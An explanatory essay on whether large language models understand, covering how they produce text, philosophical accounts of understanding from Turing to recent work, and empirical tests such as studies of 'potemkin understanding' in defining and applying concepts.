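# Do Large Language Models Understand? Their Answers, Their Internal Organisation and Their History

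## What the question asks and how language models produce answers

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units with adjustable connections. Its developers train it first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They can explain a concept, compare it with others, extend it to new cases and point out where someone has misused it. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether a system that does these things understands the concept, and part of the disagreement is about what "understand" means.

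In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who studies what AI models have learned, describes a test question. Someone standing on grass wants to balance a stove pot, an inflatable beach ball and a marble in a stack, with the marble at the top. In what order should they go? Vafa reports that language models get this right, although the question was presumably not in their training data. Suppose the person then asks what "balance" means here, and the model answers that a thing balances when its weight lies directly over whatever holds it up. The person also asks how a marble on a ball differs from a marble in a bowl, and the model answers that a nudge sends the marble off the ball, but in the bowl it rolls back to the bottom. A teacher who heard these answers from a pupil would say that the pupil understood balance. What would have to be true of the model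 for it to understand balance too?

Perhaps giving apt answers like these reliably, including about new cases, is all it takes to understand balance. Or perhaps the answers must also come from the right internal organisation, something inside the model that tracks how weight and support are related. Others hold that the model's words mean something only if the model has the right history, for instance one of taking part in the practices in which people use those words. Assessing these views requires some knowledge of how a model produces its replies.

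### From text to numbers and back

A neural network works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, each with its own number. The fragments need not mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291.

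The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next given the tokens so far, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). In an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the most probable token after "To be or not to" might be "be". Software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs.

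Most current models compute the probabilities with a design known as the transformer, a stack of layers that work one after another. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers that does not yet depend on the neighbouring words, and the layers then revise it. A mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens. For example, the list for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. Other components combine this information and retrieve associated facts. Every layer reads these lists and adds its results to them. The lists therefore serve as a shared internal state, and layers pass information to later layers only through that state. After the last layer, the model converts the state into probabilities for the next token.

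Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare this to a jury that deliberates in relays. Each day a new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left on a communal table, adds its own and goes home. Nobody presides and no juror sees the whole case, yet on the last day the jury must return a single verdict. The panels stand for the layers, the table for the shared state and the verdict for the next token. The comparison is limited because jurors understand what they read, and we shouldn't assume that layers do. But it shows why a search for a single place in the model where understanding is located could fail.

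What each layer computes depends on its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. A large model has billions or trillions of weights. In pre-training, an automatic procedure runs the network over a collection of text, often trillions of words long, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations, and then on people's judgements of which of its replies are better, which makes replies of the preferred kind more probable.

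Many current models go through further post-training that leads them to write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning consists of ordinary tokens from the same loop. Each token becomes part of the model's next input, so the text works like scratch paper, and Keller and Eisenmann report that it improves results on logic and relational reasoning tasks. The text may or may not also describe how the model arrived at its answer.

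Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot reason or understand because it only predicts tokens. The inference fails because post-training optimises the model for things other than predicting the next token, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann make the same point with evolution, whose objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, but which produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Rejecting this inference does not show that language models understand, since a simple objective can also produce a collection of shortcuts.

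### Understanding a sentence, a subject and a reason

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes three kinds of understanding. Linguistic understanding is competence with words and their meanings. Objectual understanding is understanding of a subject, such as politics or grammar, whose parts depend on one another. Understanding-why concerns a particular fact, as when someone understands why the house burnt down. Someone can understand the sentence "the marble is balanced on the ball" linguistically while knowing no mechanics and having no idea why the marble has just fallen off.

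*Some Models of Linguistic Understanding* divides linguistic understanding further, into the lasting ability to understand a sentence, the episode in which someone uses that ability, and the state that person is in afterwards. In a language model, the ability would belong to the trained weights, and the episode would be a single run over a particular text.

Understanding a subject or a reason takes more than knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) observes that a person can know that it is raining by opening their eyes, and know almost nothing else about rain. But even understanding why a coffee cup spilled requires connecting the spill with something else, such as the knee that knocked the table.

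The kinds of understanding also differ in how much error they tolerate. A man who blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why his house burnt down. Philosophers are more lenient about understanding a subject. Catherine Elgin gives the example of a child of seven or eight who thinks that humans descended from apes. This is strictly false, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor, but the child has some grasp of evolution. So a mistake in a model's reply can show that it doesn't understand why something happened, while leaving open how well it understands the subject. Success in one kind of understanding also doesn't guarantee success in another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can work out that a colleague praised only for always being on time is probably not held in high regard. This is good evidence that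 they understand language, but much weaker evidence that they understand offices or why this colleague disappoints people.

### What understanding consists in and what indicates it

The most systematic guide to these questions is *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers in cognitive science, philosophy, computer science and psychology. It starts with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a stored list of measured times and distances, and computes nothing. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. Because the formula ignores air resistance, EQUATION scores lower than LOOK-UP on one test, 76% against 83%. Two scientists agree on all of these facts, but Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP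 understands falling objects better, while Dr Decode concludes that EQUATION does.

More testing of the same sort will not settle their disagreement, because they differ over how a test score relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode thinks it is fallible evidence of something separate from the score. Chen and colleagues call this the difference between what constitutes understanding and what merely indicates it.

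On the ability account, understanding a subject means being able to do certain things with it. Someone who holds this view need not agree with Dr Benchmark about LOOK-UP. EQUATION can answer questions about times missing from the list and LOOK-UP cannot, so EQUATION has the stronger claim to understanding if handling new cases is one of the abilities that count. The difficulty for this account is inferring ability from performance. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized ones without air around them. Any finite set of answers is consistent with more than one ability, which is one reason for researchers to look inside the systems.

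On the organisation account, which Chen and colleagues call model-based, understanding depends on a system's internal structures and processes. EQUATION understands better than the other system, even over a range of cases where the two give identical answers, because it represents how distance depends on time. It is hard to say which internal properties matter and how to detect them. These properties must also affect what the system does. We would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded the law but they kept misapplying it. Some accounts therefore combine organisation with ability.

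One can add further requirements to either account, such as a requirement about the system's history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient named Alex over many sessions, and that sessions with a different Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that it understands only the first Alex is relying on how it reached that state. Chen and colleagues know of no general theory of understanding based on history. Philosophers have developed the idea mainly for language, where some hold that a word's meaning depends on a chain of use leading back to the thing it names. The other possible requirement is conscious experience.

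A test of BERT, an early language model, shows why the difference between constitution and evidence matters in practice. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe the test, in which a system reads a short argument and chooses which of two statements fits it. One argument holds that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not be shut out of full citizenship for life. The choice is between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT came close to human scores, but researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to give away the right choice. When they removed these clues, BERT's score dropped to roughly the level of guessing. On both accounts, BERT does not deserve credit for understanding, but the ability account says this is because it never had the ability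 its score suggested, while the organisation account says it is because the score came from the wrong source, which would have been true even if nobody had thought of altering the test.

Scores can also understate what a system can do. Millière and Buckner point out that a system may fail a task for reasons unrelated to the capacity the task is meant to measure.

### Which system, and understanding of what

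The question "Do language models understand?" does not specify which system is meant or what it is supposed to understand. Chen and colleagues rewrite it as "Does S understand T?", where S is a particular system and T is the target of understanding.

S might be a whole class of systems, one trained network with its weights fixed, or that network together with a web search, a calculator or a person who prompts it step by step. We make similar distinctions about people when we ask whether a graduate understands logic, whether the graduate can manage with pencil and paper, or whether the scientific community understands something. Most of the products people use are combinations. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists external memory, tools and document retrieval among the parts that shape their behaviour. If an assistant brings up a remark from last month, the remark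 may have been stored in a file outside the network, in which case remembering it took both the network and the file.

The target, T, needs to be specified just as carefully. According to the Harvard Gazette, Vafa and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan and then asked it for routes. It gave accurate directions 99% of the time, but when they tried to assemble a map from its output, they found invented roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonal routes across a right-angled grid. The model therefore does very well if T is "how to get from one address to another" and badly if T is "the layout of Manhattan". Because it was trained only on directions, the result does not show that a general language model has the same defect, but it does show that a model can score 99% on one target and produce something close to nonsense on a closely related one.

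### From "stochastic parrots" to the present dispute

The best-known phrase in the debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper is mainly about the risks of ever larger models, and it describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". Emily Bender, a linguist, told Tech Brew (*Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*, 2021) that the technology is at bottom pattern recognition, and that the metaphor was meant to keep people from being fooled by the result.

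Taken literally, the phrase is wrong about current models. They memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they also produce text found nowhere in their training data. A more careful sceptic accepts this but holds that the models succeed on cases that resemble their training examples and become unreliable on other cases, which experiments can test.

When Mitchell and Krakauer surveyed the debate in 2023, the field was almost evenly split. Of the 480 language technology researchers who responded to a 2022 poll, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so those who agreed did not necessarily think that any model at the time understood anything.

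Mitchell and Krakauer asked whether it is a category error to say that language models understand, whether the models form concepts like those that people reason with, and whether vast numbers of statistical correlations could serve the same purpose without such concepts. They also judged that, apart from "limited sparks", the models of the time could not generalise robustly, reason about what would have happened otherwise or explain their understanding to others. That judgement has become outdated much faster than the questions, as leading models have since matched or surpassed people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Few sceptics now rely on poor scores alone.

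The disagreement has continued since the change. Queloz and Beckmann find three camps in it: those who freely apply words like "understanding" to language models, those who insist on statistical or mathematical terms, and those who think the question does not matter as long as the output is good. To argue against the last two, they describe a doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a model and must decide whether to rely on it. She consulted the model because the patient's case is odd, so its score of 95% on a medical benchmark does not show whether it is right about this patient. She needs to know whether its answer tracks how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related or only the patterns of medical prose. They argue that even if she calls the first kind of answer "structure-tracking pattern-matching", she is drawing the distinction that people have always drawn with the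 word "understanding". The argument is strong against those who think the question does not matter. It is weaker against someone who agrees that the doctor needs the distinction but thinks that understanding also requires something else, such as a history of dealing with patients.

### The place of consciousness

Consciousness, or subjective experience, is one candidate for that something further, but there are good reasons to treat it as a separate question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, can feel strongly that they understand something when their explanation is very bad. There is also no widely accepted way to measure experience, so if we had to measure it before deciding whether models understand, we might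 never decide. And the dispute over machine consciousness has its own arguments. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that present language models are not conscious, and links this to their not continuing to learn as people do. If Hoel is right, that settles whether they understand only for people who already believe that understanding requires consciousness.

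Chen and colleagues report a recent line of thought, to which David Bourget has contributed, that conscious imagining seems essential to understanding. A person may accept that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still gain something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. A defender of the ability account can reply that the gain is just an improved ability to judge and compare sizes. Proponents of the imagining view think that something would be missing without the conscious imagining, even if the person made all the same judgements.

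Other objections concern the role of experience in understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer relay the argument that understanding a tickle means connecting a word with a sensation, which a language model has never had. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes "functional understanding", the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from an embodied and experiential kind, and denies that language models have the second.

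Chen and colleagues suggest a way to take such cases seriously without making experience part of understanding itself. Perhaps nobody can build an adequate internal model of love without having felt it. The feeling would then be a cause of the understanding, and the understanding would consist in the resulting model. Experience would be required only as part of the history that produced the model. This requirement is most plausible for things like love, grief and tickles, where the experience is a large part of what there is to understand, and much less plausible for falling objects.

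## Understanding as the ability to explain, compare, generalise and critique

The demand that a machine feel something before it counts as thinking goes back to the first electronic computers. On 9 June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson told an audience in London that he would not accept that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, not "by the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the sonnet. Alan Turing, who had worked out the mathematics of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, was Jefferson's colleague at the University of Manchester. Turing (1950) answered him in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed the Turing test.

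Jefferson's lecture also repeated Descartes's point that a parrot says only what someone has taught it and never uses words to express its own thoughts. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) reports that Turing marked this passage in his copy. Until then Turing had preferred chess as a test of machine intelligence, but Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher at Manchester, had dismissed chess because its rules could be specified. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) uses this history to answer the complaint that a test of conversation is biased towards humans. Turing's critics had picked language as the ability machines would never master, and he accepted it as the test.

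In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. To deal with the sonnet, Turing leaves out the person, which turns the game into an oral examination. Teachers already use these to find out whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

Turing imagines that the machine has written the sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. This is correct, because the line would lose one of its ten syllables. The question tests explanation, because the machine has to say what the choice of words depends on. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Here the machine has to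 compare the two seasons as compliments, because metre can't decide between them.

The examiner then tries to trick the machine by arguing that Dickens's Mr Pickwick reminds one of Christmas, that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one and Christmas is special. This tests critique, because each of the examiner's remarks is reasonable and the machine has to find the step at which the argument goes wrong. The dialogue tests generalisation the least of the four abilities. The machine must extend the comparison between a person and a day to Mr Pickwick, who is not in the sonnet, but the examiner never asks it to fix another line or write a new one.

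Turing thought that Jefferson would not dismiss a machine that kept up answers of this quality as "an easy contrivance", like a gramophone record of someone reading a poem. If Jefferson still insisted on feelings, Turing argued, he would have to say that the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. Turing was arguing about how we find out whether someone thinks or understands, and did not claim here that understanding is only a matter of giving such answers. Chen and colleagues point out that Turing offered a criterion for intelligence, which has to be extended to give an account of what understanding consists in. Several philosophers have given such accounts.

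### Understanding as a set of abilities

Alison Hills, a philosopher who works mainly on ethics, put forward a list of six abilities in 2009 and defended the approach more generally in *Understanding Why* (2016). Let p be a fact and q the reason for it, and let p′ and q′ be a similar fact and its reason. For example, p might be that ice floats on water and q that ice is less dense than water, while p′ is that solid candle wax sinks in melted wax and q′ that solid wax is denser than melted wax. On the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who understands why p can

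- follow another person's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in their own words;
- conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
- conclude from q′ that p′ is true, or probably true;
- give q as the explanation when told that p;
- give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

Hills holds that understanding why p requires each of these abilities to some degree, and that some cases may require others as well. The wax item is the most important test in the example, because a child who has memorised "ice floats because it is less dense" can pass several of the other items but can't work out from that sentence what wax does. Giving the child more sentences wouldn't help either. Hills argues that a person could have all the extra facts and still lack the judgement to form new, related beliefs that are true.

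The philosopher of science James Woodward offers a single test of understanding, which is whether someone can answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" The test gives a clearer meaning to "seeing" or "grasping" how things are connected, words that writers on understanding often use but that explain very little. Stephen Grimm, one of Chen's co-authors, has defended a similar view, on which a person who grasps a system can work out how a change in one part would or would not affect the others. For example, someone who understands why ice floats knows that an ice cube twice as big would still float.

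In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what happens at the moment when a person understands. In his example, one man writes down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches and suddenly says "Now I can go on". The formula n² + n − 1 may have occurred to the second man, or he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or just thought "that's easy" and written 41. Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding, because the formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it, and someone else could continue the series correctly without any of these thoughts. The surrounding circumstances justify the man in saying that he can go on, for instance that he has learnt algebra and used such formulas before.

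Defenders of the ability account conclude from this that we should stop looking for an inner event and look at what the person can do. Chen and colleagues describe how others have extended Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use into the claim that understanding is use. On this view, a person who can use the word "bottle" appropriately in different contexts understands it. But the circumstances Wittgenstein mentions include training, which defenders of the history account emphasise.

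In *Understanding: not know-how*, Emily Sullivan argues against the view that understanding is a skill, like riding a bicycle. She accepts that understanding why involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, but argues that ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same abilities. The ability account is compatible with either view, as long as the abilities are what matters.

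### The four capacities

Explaining a fact means naming something it depends on and saying how, in enough detail for a listener to work out what would have happened if that thing had been different. Comparing two things means saying how they are alike or different and which of those likenesses and differences matter to the question. Generalising means applying an account to a case it was not given for, and recognising the cases it does not fit. Critiquing means finding where an explanation, an argument or a use of a concept goes wrong and saying why, while leaving sound ones alone. The last condition is needed because someone who objected to everything would also object to every error. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa sets a similar condition on grasping, which in his account requires a reliable ability to tell good explanations from bad ones.

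Here are four questions about ice, each with an answer that shows the capacity and another that has only the sound of it.

| Capacity | Question | Answer that shows the capacity | Answer that only sounds as if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Why does ice float on water? | Water molecules lock into an open pattern when they freeze, which takes up about 9% more room. A piece of ice held under water therefore weighs less than the water it pushes aside, and the water pushes it back up. | Ice floats because of its buoyancy, which results from the unique molecular properties of water. |
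| Comparing | How does floating ice differ from a floating steel ship? | Ice is less dense than water, so every fragment of it floats. Steel is much denser, and the ship floats only because its hull keeps water out of a large space full of air. | Both float, but ice is a natural substance and a ship is a complex engineered structure. |
| Generalising | Does solid candle wax float on melted wax? | No. Wax shrinks as it sets, so the solid is denser and sinks. Water is unusual in this respect. | Yes. As ice shows, a solid floats on its own liquid. |
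| Critiquing | A pupil says that ice floats because it has air bubbles in it. Is that right? | No. Bubbles make some ice float a little higher, but clear ice with no bubbles floats as well. | That is a good start, but it oversimplifies a complex phenomenon. |

Of the weak answers, only the one about wax is plainly false. The others are hard to fault because they commit the speaker to so little. The reply to the pupil would fit almost any pupil's account of almost anything, and the remark about buoyancy doesn't indicate what would happen if the glass held something other than water.

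A good answer can also come from memory, which is why Turing's examiner keeps asking questions. One could ask what would happen to the ice if the glass held pure alcohol. It would sink, because ice weighs about 0.92 grams per cubic centimetre and alcohol about 0.79. One can also ask why an explanation works. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds a formal logic with numbered levels of understanding. At level 1 a person has an explanation, such as that ice floats because it is less dense than water. Ordinary understanding, at level 2, also requires an explanation of why the first one works, in this case why being less dense makes a thing float. Wei gives the example of a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire but cannot explain how wiring could do that, and so is still at level 1. Higher levels stand for stricter standards, and a person with ideal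 understanding would meet all of them.

The right standard for understanding depends on the setting. A teacher may credit a child with understanding the Earth's orbit for saying "The Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around", but that answer would not be enough in an astrophysics seminar. Wei points out that the child would still have that understanding in the seminar, where the standard is higher.

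### The ability argument

With these definitions in hand, the argument that language models can understand runs as follows.

1. Whatever can reliably explain, compare, generalise and critique in some subject, over a wide range of questions that includes new ones, understands that subject to the degree that it can do these things.
2. Good answers to a varied and searching set of questions are good evidence of that general ability.
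3. Some language models give such answers in some subjects.
4. There is therefore good evidence that those models understand those subjects.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 3 is a matter for testing, while the other two raise philosophical questions.

There are good reasons to accept premise 1. We apply this standard to one another. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands density asks about ice and wax, not about what the pupil feels. The premise also explains why the parrot doesn't understand, since it can repeat an answer but can't produce the next one. Finally, abilities come in degrees, which explains why understanding does too.

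Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, points out that only people and animals lifted things before there were machines, yet nobody now objects that a forklift doesn't really lift. Masley thinks that describing AI in human terms misleads when it implies abilities a model lacks, but that avoiding those terms also misleads when it implies a model lacks abilities it has.

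### Whether a finite set of answers can reveal a general ability

Wittgenstein's number series shows the difficulty with premise 2. The formula n² + n − 1 gives 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and then 41. Adding (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) leaves the first five numbers unchanged, because the product is zero when n is 1 to 5, but makes the sixth number 161. A pupil who has written the first five numbers could therefore be following either formula. Asking for a hundred more would not help in principle, since a formula with a longer product would fit those as well.

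This can't be a reason to give up testing, or we could never credit a child with knowing how to add. We credit the child because we know a lot about how children learn and what mistakes they make, and children do not pick up the second formula from a few numbers. We have much less of this knowledge about language models.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that it is risky to infer one capacity from another in language models, because their answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. When a person explains something well, we expect them also to be able to predict it, diagnose what has gone wrong with it and reason about how it might have been different. This is sensible because these capacities go together fairly reliably in people, which is why an oral examination can be short. But a model's good explanation of why ice floats may be weak evidence of how it will do with the wax.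 The inference also fails in the other direction, because a model that answers poorly may have a sound procedure that other mechanisms outweighed.

A further worry is that a machine may have been prepared for the test. Turing wanted a machine to learn for itself and not be groomed for the game. In a lecture of about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes, he said that arranging a machine's experiences so that they built it up into an intended form would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. This can be read as a condition on the machine's history, which would concede something to the history account, or as a point about evidence. A pupil who has seen the examination paper beforehand may understand the subject, but we can't tell from the marks. Developers have strong reasons to train their models towards well-known tests, and Chen and colleagues note that performance on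 a test becomes poor evidence of understanding once someone has optimised a system for it.

Premise 2 should therefore require questions that are new to the model, vary both relevant and irrelevant details, and test each capacity separately. Even then, the answers support a claim only about roughly the range of cases the questions covered. An examiner who asks twenty good questions about floating and sinking learns something about how well the model understands density, but little about how well it understands physics.

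### Understanding without explanation

Some people also seem to understand things they can't explain. Native English speakers know that "a big red balloon" is right and "a red big balloon" is odd, but most could not give the rule. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 2009 that someone can understand why a planet sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky by watching the motion in a planetarium, without being able to put the explanation into words. Such cases are a problem for Hills, who thinks understanding requires being able to explain in one's own words. They are consistent with premise 1, under which the four capacities are enough for understanding but may not be necessary. The planetarium visitor may still pass Woodward's test by pointing to where the planet would appear if the Earth moved more slowly.

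Christoph Kelp's objection, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes further. Kelp imagines a being that knows everything, including which facts follow from which, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. He thinks that it understands everything, although it manipulates nothing in its mind. One reply is that the being may have these abilities without using them. If it could not answer any question about what would happen if things were different, it is far from obvious that it understands anything.

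More often, people think they can explain something and then find that they can't. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker, or absent, for facts such as the capitals of countries, procedures such as baking biscuits, and the plots of films.

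The result supports the ability account over any view that relies on the feeling of understanding, because trying to explain exposed a gap that participants had not noticed through introspection. It also gives a reason not to set the bar too high. Many adults use zips every day but can't describe how the slider forces the teeth together. It seems better to say that they understand how to use a zip but not how it works than to say that they don't understand zips. If a language model had to explain mechanisms flawlessly before getting any credit for understanding, it would be held to a standard that few people meet.

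The programme committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules require a video of an author explaining the work. This is a weaker test than Turing's, because nobody can interrupt a recording to ask questions, and an author could read out an explanation written by a model.

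### Whether the ability is enough

If a model has all four capacities over a wide range of cases, does it need anything more to understand? Turing noticed that people tend to lose respect for an achievement once they learn how a machine might do it, because the method must be mechanical and so seems to them "really rather base". In a 1948 report he wrote that one man might consider an object intelligent and another not, because the second had found out the rules of its behaviour. If people hesitate over language models for this reason, their hesitation reflects how they judge machines and is not evidence that the models lack understanding.

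Sometimes, though, learning how answers were produced should change our minds about whether the answerer understands. A teacher might discover, for example, that a pupil's brilliant answers came through an earpiece. The ability account can handle this case, because the pupil couldn't answer well without the earpiece and so never had the ability. A harder case is a system that would keep answering well without any outside help, but produces its answers in a way that seems wrong to us. Under the ability account, such a system understands.

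Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what sort of word "understand" is. "Lift" describes a result, so any method of getting the load off the ground counts. "Remember" also depends on how the result came about. Someone with a vivid and accurate mental picture of a beach they have never visited doesn't remember the beach, even if they can answer every question about it. Masley's forklift example shows that some words apply to machines as easily as to people, but it doesn't show that "understand" is one of them.

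The defender's best reply is that if the missing ingredient would change the answer to any question, the ability account already includes it, and if it wouldn't, it is hard to see why a teacher or a doctor should care about it. I think this reply is strong for those two professions, but people do care about some things that never show up in answers, such as whether a friend's apology was sincere.

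A further difficulty is that, in practice, nobody can check every answer to every question. The doctor imagined by Queloz and Beckmann, who has an unusual patient, therefore needs to know how the model reached its diagnosis. A defender of the ability account can agree, and add that the doctor wants to know this so she can judge whether to expect a correct answer in this case. On that view, facts about a model's internal workings are evidence of understanding, not part of it, but they may be the best evidence available for untested cases.

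## How language models perform when asked to explain, compare, generalise and critique

The ability argument rests partly on the factual premise that some language models explain, compare, generalise and critique well in some subjects, even when the questions are new. Since 2025 researchers have tested all four capacities. The most revealing tests require a model to do two things that usually go together in people, such as defining a concept and then using it.

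### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why a few dozen exam questions can test a person's understanding of concepts that have endless possible applications. They argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and do so consistently. A haiku, for example, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes that the middle line has eight will define the haiku wrongly, write faulty ones and reject good ones, so a single well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

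The paper states this formally. Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, including definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each item in X the value 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a smallest set of items such that, for any f in F_h, if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. A person who gets every item in S right must therefore have the correct interpretation. This may not hold for language models, because they may have interpretations that no person would have. If a model gets every item in S right but its f differs from f*, it has "potemkin understanding". The name refers to the sham villages that, according to legend, the minister Grigory Potemkin used to impress Catherine the Great.

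The paper's best-known example involves GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and whose third line lacked its last word, and it filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it does not. A pupil might make the same error in the poem by misunderstanding the scheme or misjudging the rhyme, but GPT-4o had explained the scheme and judged the rhyme correctly.

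To find out how common such cases are, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also use the concept. They ran two further tests, on nine models, to check whether each model's answers were consistent with one another.

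| Test | What the model had to do | Rate in the paper | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Say whether an example is an instance of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | Write an instance that meets some extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one | 0.40 | 40% |
| Incoherence | Judge an example that the same model had written | 0.22 | 11% |
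| Self-grading | Grade answers that the same model had written | 0.62 | 31% |

The last two columns differ because the paper doubles some of its rates. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question gets half of them wrong, and doubling turns that half into 1, so that 1 always stands for guessing. The classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that models misjudged about 28 examples in 100, not 55. The researchers did not double the rates for generating and editing, where guessing would hardly ever succeed. (The version in the conference proceedings prints 0.44 as the average for classification, but its figures for the seven models average 0.55.)

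The incoherence test checks whether a model has a wrong but consistent idea of a concept or no consistent idea at all. Each model wrote five instances and five non-instances of every concept, then judged in separate conversations whether each was an instance. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and Claude 3.5 did slightly worse than chance on game theory. But among early models trained in written reasoning, o3-mini contradicted itself in fewer than 2% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%.

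### How much the failure rates prove

Failure rates differ greatly between subjects, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 wrote and edited examples of psychological biases without failure, yet misjudged 31% of the examples it was asked to classify. Those examples were posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. In game theory, where definitions are exact, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9%. Some of the failures on biases may therefore be disagreements about borderline posts.

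Generation tasks were hardest in game theory, where Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all of them. One task was to write a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes that no player can improve on without making another worse off. Someone who understands the idea might still need several attempts with pencil and paper, so a model's failure may come from difficulty keeping track of nine pairs of numbers rather than from misunderstanding the idea.

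There is also no human score to compare these rates with. Mancoridis and colleagues offer selected mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. They may be right about "out" and "soft", although a pupil in a hurry could probably make the same mistake. It is much less obvious that a person who can define the sunk cost fallacy will reliably recognise it in a forum post. Most teachers have met pupils who can recite a definition but not apply it, and for those pupils the definition isn't a keystone. The researchers partly anticipated this objection and repeated the analysis with stricter keystones, which also required several correct classifications. Success on further questions improved only modestly.

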